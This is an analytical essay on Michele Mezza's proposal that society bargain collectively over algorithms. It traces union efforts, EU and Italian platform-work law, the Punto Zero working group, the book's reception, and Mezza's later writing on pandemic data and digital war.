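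Universities appeal to Mezza because they both use digital systems and validate them. They could check research and help to reprogram algorithms. But he acknowledges that the firms Italy's leading universities ought to be checking also fund and sponsor them. He contrasts them with American universities that, he says, backed the ethics staff whom Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook had pushed out. A platform can also change its feed without any university's approval, and it holds the data that researchers would need to object. EU law now helps by giving approved researchers a right to request some of that data, but this leverage comes from the law, not from the universities themselves.

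Mezza has in mind professions such as journalists, doctors, lawyers, engineers and public officials, whose discretionary judgements software is starting to replace. He expects the decisive contest to be in health care. A hospital gets little from a diagnostic system if the doctors responsible for the diagnosis refuse to rely on it. His main doubt is whether the professions will take up the issue, since he complained that the journalists' own congress had ignored it.

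Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios may not require them to use AI. The strike began just after Mezza wrote about the EU's list of 19 services. It is good evidence for his view that professions can bargain over computation, but the screenwriters won as organised workers, one of the categories he had just dismissed.

### Law without bargaining

Legal rights might be enough without any of these negotiators. Mezza grants that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, hinder the owners' unilateral power, and he cites the "slender" intervention of Italy's privacy authority. He presumably meant its March 2023 order against ChatGPT, which won changes without factory councils or a mass movement. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the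 use of their data in training.

He replies that law is a precondition but doesn't settle anything. Without social pressure and continual negotiation, he argues, even the best rules turn into bureaucracy, especially now that technology changes every quarter instead of every decade. The Digital Services Act offers some support for this. It requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but Meta's apps kept returning users to the profiled one. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice. As Mezza predicts, a group outside government had to make the rule work, but it went to court instead of bargaining, and it acted on behalf of users.

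Mezza wrote the 2023 essay partly to respond to another proposed remedy, open knowledge. The Forum Disuguaglianze e Diversità, an Italian alliance of researchers and civic groups, had just issued a manifesto for "freeing knowledge to reduce inequalities", which the economist and former minister Fabrizio Barca presented in the weekly *L'Espresso*. Mezza welcomes the manifesto as a way out of political paralysis. But he compares its proposals to the Workers' Statute and asks who will be the FLM.

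Mezza has the stronger argument here, at least for platforms. Google runs its data centres on Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and change, yet this has not given Google's users a say in its rankings. Open knowledge is valuable because it lets people build alternatives, but it gives them no say over the service that their friends or customers already use. Mezza makes a similar point about Covid vaccines. He notes that some of the manufacturers were European, but that Europe lacked a public power that imposed conditions and helped draw up and check the protocols.

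### The workers he left out

Susanna Camusso, then leader of the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation, called for bargaining over algorithms before Mezza's book appeared. VareseNews' *Camusso su Fabbrica 4.0* (2017) quotes her as saying that an algorithm does not produce itself, but comes from the inputs the company has given it. In *Relazione*, a speech of 29 January, Camusso (2018) called for bargaining over those inputs. "We must bargain over the algorithm," she said, adding that she meant it literally and not only for platforms.

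Her example is a shop where software sets staff rotas from live customer counts, so workers learn their shifts at very short notice. A union there could demand a minimum notice period or shift length, and a programmer could enter either as a number. These demands are more concrete than anything Mezza proposes, and the union and employer already meet to discuss pay.

Workers can also do damage by striking. Scipioni (2018), in *Organizzazione del lavoro e digitalizzazione tra rischi ed opportunità*, described just-in-time production as refined but vulnerable, as strikes in Amazon's supply chain had shown. Mancini (2018), in *Contrattare l’algoritmo*, described eight companies where management had involved the union in advance in decisions about adopting new technology, or at least about its effects. Because she chose the companies for that reason, they show that such bargaining is possible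 but not how common it is. They also fit a proverb Mezza likes, about hunting jaguars by waiting at the ponds where they drink instead of chasing them across the savannah. For Mezza, the ponds stand for research and application design, where people can still change a system before it spreads.

Camusso admitted that the union was losing ground among subcontractors and on platforms, and asked what skills it would need to bargain over inputs. She also said that union agreements assume stable machinery, whereas this kind keeps changing. That is a difficulty for Mezza, who thinks the law is too slow for digital technology, because Italy's national labour agreements usually run for three years. VareseNews' *Dalla macchina a vapore all’algoritmo. L’innovazione digitale va contrattata* (2019) reports that by July 2018 she could say the CGIL had begun to bargain over the algorithm. When Mezza complained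 in 2023 that the CGIL's congress had ignored artificial intelligence, he left out this history.

Delivery riders have most tested the idea that computation can be bargained and fought over. Deliveroo's Italian booking system scored riders on reliability and on working at peak times, and let those with high scores choose shifts first. A rider who cancelled late because of a strike lost points just like one who didn't turn up. Despite the riders' weak position at work, three CGIL unions sued, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna found the system discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000.

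In October 2024 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive. Lai (2025), in *Brevi note sul lavoro tramite piattaforme digitali*, singles out its legal presumption that platform workers are employees and the rights it gives workers to information and consultation. The directive also addresses Camusso's question about skills by letting workers' representatives call in an expert to examine an automated system, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. But consultation only lets the representatives be heard and doesn't give them a veto.

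Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Italy first addressed some of the same issues in an emergency decree that spring, which CGIL (2026) called partial and full of gaps. The government's fuller draft followed in July, and the Chamber of Deputies published it as *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026). The draft bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. It requires them to tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions and how much these matter, and to give workers' representatives fuller details before using a system. The draft would make disclosure, the mildest of Mezza's demands, a legal duty, but only towards people who work through the platform.

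The final version took effect on 2 December as legislative decree 208/2026. According to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026), only a human can now deactivate a rider's account, except for security blocks of up to 72 hours, and riders can find out how much customers' reviews affect their work. Fines mostly run from €3,000 to €10,000 and reach €60,000 in serious cases involving at least 50 workers, which is not much for a multinational.

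NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme digitali regolate dalla contrattazione collettiva* (2026) reports that a new Article 20, the main change from the July draft, promotes collective bargaining as the primary way to put rights over algorithmic management into practice. This is close to what Mezza asked for in 2018, but the state has encouraged the bargaining by law, and it will involve workers and exclude the customers whose ratings feed the same system.

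## Reception in Italy and Mezza's later restatements

The Italian left received Mezza's book most warmly. In *il manifesto*, Vita calls it precise and well documented, and recommends it as a way to see that the Facebook scandal was business as usual rather than a dark plot or a one-off. He thinks nobody controls the machine behind the scandal any longer, and compares it to Frankenstein's monster, with makers who now apologise for it. His praise for the documentation carries less weight because the same article contains the muddle over Mueller's 37 pages.

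Vita says Mezza has an excellent adviser in Karl Marx, and lists the *Grundrisse*, the third volume of *Capital*, the *Manuscripts* and Marx's early journalism for the *Rheinische Zeitung*. Vita doesn't say which passages matter, but two fit well. Marx argued in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, that wealth comes to depend less on hours worked than on the general state of science. Giorello made a similar point about steam engines at the Milan discussion. On this view, knowledge that a whole society produced ends up inside machines that a few people own, much as Mezza says of algorithms. In 1842 Marx attacked a bill to treat gathering fallen wood as theft, although the poor had a customary right to it. A critic of the platforms could say the same about the data people leave online. But Marx is an odd adviser for a theory of bargaining, since he criticised unions for fighting only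 the effects of the wage system.

Vita sees negotiating algorithms as the solution, which requires a counter-power to the internet oligarchs. He expects the "molecular rebellions" of Mezza's chapter title to build this counter-power, starting in schools and cities, until they create a different common sense. The communist thinker Antonio Gramsci often used the terms "molecular" and "common sense", the first for small changes in people's outlook that add up to a political shift. Vita gives no example of such a rebellion, so it is hard to see how scattered acts of defiance would produce a body that Facebook has to negotiate with.

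China, the "algorithm-nation", is even less help, because its digital wall moves control from foreign companies to the state and gives users none. Vita presents the wall as an open defence against the kind of interference that he believes helped elect Trump, but it also lets the Chinese government decide what its citizens read.

Vita also complains that the parties of the left had not even considered the subject. He was partly right. In December 2017 the blog Valigia Blu asked Italian parties to promise to disclose their bots and personalised advertisements. According to Punto Zero's *Persuasori social*, a report on digital election campaigns, only the Five Star Movement and Possibile, a small party of the left, had signed by the time the polls closed. But five weeks before the vote Camusso had called for bargaining over the algorithm, and politicians from the Democratic Party and Sinistra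 Italiana, as well as Mezza, took part in the working group behind the Punto Zero report.

### At a table with Facebook and Google

Punto Zero was a joint project of a research centre at Turin's Polytechnic, the left-leaning Centro per la Riforma dello Stato (CRS) and a private foundation. Its 15-member working group ran from November 2017 to April 2018. Mezza represented the journalists' professional body, alongside representatives of Facebook Italia, Google Italia, three parties, the CGIL and the communications regulator. The organisers briefed the participants on the research, interviewed them individually and then brought them together three times. This is probably the closest Mezza came to the negotiation he describes between owners and organised users.

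The participants largely agreed that voters should know who had paid for a personalised political advertisement, whom it targeted and what it cost, and that there should be a public archive of each campaign's messages. Most preferred a law modelled on a bill then before the US Congress, while a minority preferred self-regulation. The participants opposed banning microtargeting and agreed that there was no evidence of foreign powers using digital propaganda to influence Italian democracy.

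The group made much less progress on the algorithms that select and order posts. It agreed that these were hard to make transparent enough to be useful without giving away the companies' intellectual property. It had nothing it could withhold from the platforms, and it left the question that mattered most to them for further study. Punto Zero recorded the group's general leaning, so the report doesn't show what Mezza or the companies' representatives each thought.

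An EU regulation later imposed much of what the group wanted for advertising. When it took full effect in October 2025, Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. Mezza's model doesn't allow for this move. A platform can drop a minor line of business and keep its users, whereas a car maker that leaves negotiations still needs its workers.

### Milan, Rome and Varese

The speakers at the Milan discussion of 24 April 2018 were friendly to Mezza but did not all agree with him. Piero Bassetti, president of the host foundation, liked the book because it treats algorithms as knowable. In Fondazione Bassetti's summary, he says that the complexity of algorithms lets people in power use them like magic, but that rulers obliged to use a knowable algorithm would be bound by it. Mezza says little about this benefit. A published formula for allocating nursery places, for example,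 stops an official from favouring a friend.

The economist Marco Vitale disagreed that algorithms were to blame. He accepted that concentrated economic and financial power justifies fear, but said democracy was melting away for lack of political and social vision. He also quoted the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wrote in 1991 that computerised campaigning and targeted mail could deliver election victories with nearly 95% confidence, at relatively low cost. Rota's figure is hard to believe, but its date supports Vitale's argument by showing that these fears predate Facebook.

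If Vitale is right, taxing or breaking up great fortunes would do more good than negotiating the weights in a news feed. Mezza could accept much of this, since he told the same audience that the battle is between many people and few, not between people and machines. But he would have to show that computing power is more than another form of wealth. His best answer is probably that computing power lets its owner learn what each reader does next, which a rich man cannot learn by buying a newspaper.

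Toni Muzi Falconi, who had written the 2016 outline with Mezza, asked what would happen once algorithms program themselves, and said that talk of democracy would then lose its meaning. Bargaining over criteria does assume that somebody at the company can set them. So far engineers can, at least in part, because they choose the data, the goal and the tests the software must pass, even when it derives its own rules.

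Mezza told the meeting that society should civilise computation through permanent negotiation rather than state rules. Silvia Figini, a statistician, had already given a counterexample from finance, which she said bans some opaque methods, such as neural networks, for certain kinds of risk. Such rules work best where a regulator already licenses the firms, as in banking, but in 2018 nobody licensed social networks.

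Nine days later Vita chaired a seminar on the book at AAMOD, an audiovisual archive of the labour movement in Rome. Blitz Quotidiano's notice lists Mezza and Federica Resta, a lawyer at the data protection authority, as introducing the discussion, along with 13 other speakers. On 8 November Mezza appeared in Varese with Giorello and Mario Tedeschini Lalli, a digital journalist, to discuss whether the journalism of algorithms was still a common good. In its article announcing the evening, VareseNews adopted almost all of Mezza's thesis and counted journalists among the negotiators.

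The same people appear repeatedly in the book's reception. Two of the speakers in Rome, as well as Tedeschini Lalli, had just been in the Punto Zero group with Mezza. A third speaker, Giulio De Petra, was on the project's steering committee. Vita reviewed the book and then chaired a seminar on it. The notices show that Mezza could bring informed people together to discuss his subject, but they are very weak evidence that those people agreed with him.

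### A party programme

Articolo Uno, a small party whose founders had left the Democratic Party in 2017, put Mezza's ideas into a programme, *DiGiTALiA* (2020). The party's innovation department wrote it with some unnamed independent experts. They finished it after 24 February 2020, since they mention a court ruling of that day. The party was then in government and held the health ministry.

The department credits *Algoritmi di libertà* by name for its picture of the digital economy. The department describes two trends: the power to predict and influence opinion that Cambridge Analytica had come to represent, and the growing traffic between machines without human involvement. It then sets the party two priorities: making computation negotiable and finding the right negotiators. Not all of this can come from the book, because the same pages quote Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism,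 which came out after the book.

The list of negotiators is narrower than the one on the book's cover. It includes cities, professions, research centres and universities, but leaves out users and consumers because the department sees them as mechanical copies of figures from the factory age. Mezza argued almost the same thing in 2023, and he may well have been one of the unnamed experts. If so, he had stopped counting consumer groups as negotiators within two years of the book's publication.

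The department also weakened the part of the argument that gave the book its subtitle. In a clumsy sentence, it proposed to "flee" the conflict of interests with the owners of computing systems and engage with them profitably instead. It also praised the big companies for saying they are willing to be governed. A governing party has reasons to write like this, but Mezza's negotiators have little to bargain with if they can't threaten conflict.

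Later chapters contradict him more openly. They use "bargaining over the algorithm" to mean using collective bargaining to share out productivity gains, with productivity targets as a benchmark for wages. Articolo Uno also says that cloud services now give any company the same computing power as the big platforms. That is true only in the sense that anyone can rent a machine, mostly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and renting one doesn't give access to those companies' data.

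The best of these objections concerns taste. Two years before Mezza told Santaniello that Spotify could make people like whatever it had decided to produce, the department argued that recommendation algorithms do not necessarily determine what people like. It pointed out that there was never a time when everyone chose freely from all the entertainment available. A few dozen television executives used to decide what Italians could watch, and for years there was only one channel, in black and white, which started at five in the afternoon. This is a fair reply to anyone nostalgic for broadcasting, but everyone in Italy could see that channel's schedule and complain about it, while nobody outside a streaming company sees what it shows other people.

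Articolo Uno dissolved into the Democratic Party in 2023. Its programme shows that politicians had read Mezza, but not that he changed any policy.

### Few academic readers

Scholars have paid the book little attention. *Politica dell'algoritmo* (Consolati and Rudan, 2024), an introduction to a group of essays on algorithms and power, lists eight examples of Italian work on digital technology and democracy, and Mezza's book is not among them. The list is only a sample, so the omission is not a judgment of the book. The main reason for the lack of attention is probably that a short popular essay without new data gives researchers little to test. It does not imply that they agree with the book or reject it.

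The introduction contains an objection that Mezza should answer. Consolati and Rudan warn that demands for transparency and accountability can reaffirm an old picture of politics, in which sovereign individuals and a neutral state make technology follow their rules. They also summarise an essay by Maurizio Ricciardi, who argues that platforms' terms of use have removed the contract-making individual on whom modern political thought was built. People who click "accept" have not negotiated anything, which is a problem for the "new social contract" on the book's cover, though it also explains why Mezza prefers collective bargaining to individual consent.

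Academics have been more interested in Mezza's later work on war. Santaniello interviewed him for a journal of digital politics. Di Corinto, who was listed as a speaker in Rome in 2018, included an interview with him in a doctoral thesis at Sapienza University on propaganda and cyberwar in the Middle East. Mezza appears in both interviews as an expert on media and conflict, and neither is a review of the 2018 book.

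### From the pandemic to permanent war

In *Il contagio dell'algoritmo* ("The contagion of the algorithm", 2020), Mezza applied the thesis to Covid-19. According to Pellizzone's summary of an online debate about the book that October, Mezza thought computing centres had become "hyperstates", able to forecast the epidemic and steer behaviour with data that governments lacked. He wanted public institutions to manage people's data, which gave the state a larger role than he had given it in Milan. But he still thought communities demanding negotiable systems would achieve more than regulation.

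Federica Lucivero, an ethicist at Oxford, accepted that states had played a secondary role in handling pandemic data, but said that they had chosen it. She thought that compulsory contact-tracing apps with location tracking would have been stronger, and that governments had passed their duties on to citizens in the name of free choice. The history of these apps supports both points, because governments did have choices but Apple and Google had narrowed them. England first built an app that stored data centrally. In a trial on the Isle of Wight, it detected only 4% of nearby iPhones, because Apple limits what apps can do in the background. The government then switched to a system designed by Apple and Google, which did not allow apps to collect location data.

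Mezza's own examples at the debate were weaker. He said that London had demanded data from Uber and Copenhagen from Airbnb, and that both cities had won. London's main dispute with Uber was about passenger safety, after unauthorised drivers had used other drivers' accounts, and a court had restored Uber's licence a month before he spoke. In the best-known Danish concession, Airbnb did agree in 2018 to report hosts' income, but to the national tax authorities rather than to Copenhagen.

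War then replaced the pandemic as Mezza's main subject. "Net-war" was already a subheading in *Algoritmi di libertà*, as Fondazione Bassetti's table of contents shows, and in 2022 he used it as the title of a book about Ukraine, in which he describes civil society as an "arsenal", a resource for combat. In *Connessi a morte* (2024) ("Connected to death"), he extends the idea to cybersecurity. The publisher begins its description of the book with the exploding pagers that killed members of Hezbollah in September 2024, and concludes that connectivity is becoming military logistics. The pagers are an imperfect example, since somebody had to hide explosives in them before a signal could set them off. De Petra (2025), in *La digitalizzazione della guerra*, praised the book for showing how closely civil and military uses of digital technology have merged. De Petra had helped steer Punto Zero, and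 CRS published both his article and Mezza's 2023 essay.

*Guerre in codice* ("Wars in code"), the latest of these books, extends the concept of war to almost everything. Giovannelli quotes its definition of war as a "molecular and totalising" phenomenon that goes beyond military combat. In 2018 Mezza had used "molecular" for the rebellions that would challenge the platforms. A philosopher of science introduced the 2018 book, while a strategic analyst, Alessandro Politi, wrote the preface to *Guerre in codice* and a cybersecurity executive, Pierguido Iezzi, wrote the afterword.

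Mezza presented the book in Varese in February 2026, with VareseNews editor Giovannelli as moderator. VareseNews' *Dati, algoritmi e sovranità* (2026) quotes him as saying that peace no longer exists as a pause between wars, because our lives are organised in files and every file can be hacked. He called profiling a form of "preventive violence". He also returned to his old worry about language, quoting the phrase "we sell ontology", which he attributed to a letter to shareholders. He linked it to the investor Peter Thiel, so he presumably meant Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded. Palantir's software sorts a client's information into types of object and relations between them. An army or a hospital that adopts it has to describe its work in those terms, which makes this a better example of "semantic forms" than any on the 2018 cover.

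Mezza's claim that sovereignty is moving from states to computing centres has some support. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian naval attack, a decision one would expect a government to make. But Ricciardi's version, as Consolati and Rudan report it, fits the evidence better. He argues that the state survives, but negotiates the extent of its sovereignty with the platforms and gives them legitimacy in return.

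The language of war makes Mezza's original proposal harder to carry out. Unions want the employers they bargain with to stay in business, and they need information about those businesses. In a war, governments and their suppliers have strong reason to keep information secret. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If all computation is part of a war, every owner of a computing system can ask for the same exemption.

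Mezza kept two of his earlier positions when he changed subject. He still names cities and local territories, alongside states, as bodies that could negotiate with the computing giants, and he wants them to begin with transparent data management and mandatory traceability. He also insists that data are commons that nobody has the right to privatise. In 2018 he had made a similar claim about algorithms and the databases behind them, comparing them to health care and public education. Articolo Uno, by contrast, wanted each person to remain in control of their own data. The two ideas conflict when a patient refuses to share a record that would help a city plan its hospitals, and Mezza has not said which should take priority.

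Mezza is more specific about journalism, his own profession. In Varese he said that news now comes to people, so journalists no longer need to distribute it and should instead certify the languages of "digital prostheses", by which he seems to mean tools such as chatbots. Some journalists have started to do this. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including Mezza's old employer Rai, graded about 3,000 AI assistants' answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Work like this can help the public see which tools to distrust. But the journalists could judge only the answers, and it was still up to the companies to correct the systems that produced them.

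Despite the talk of war, Mezza ended the evening by saying that these were the ten happiest years in human history, because billions of people could now enter the public space and inform others from below. He had said much the same about the internet in 2011.
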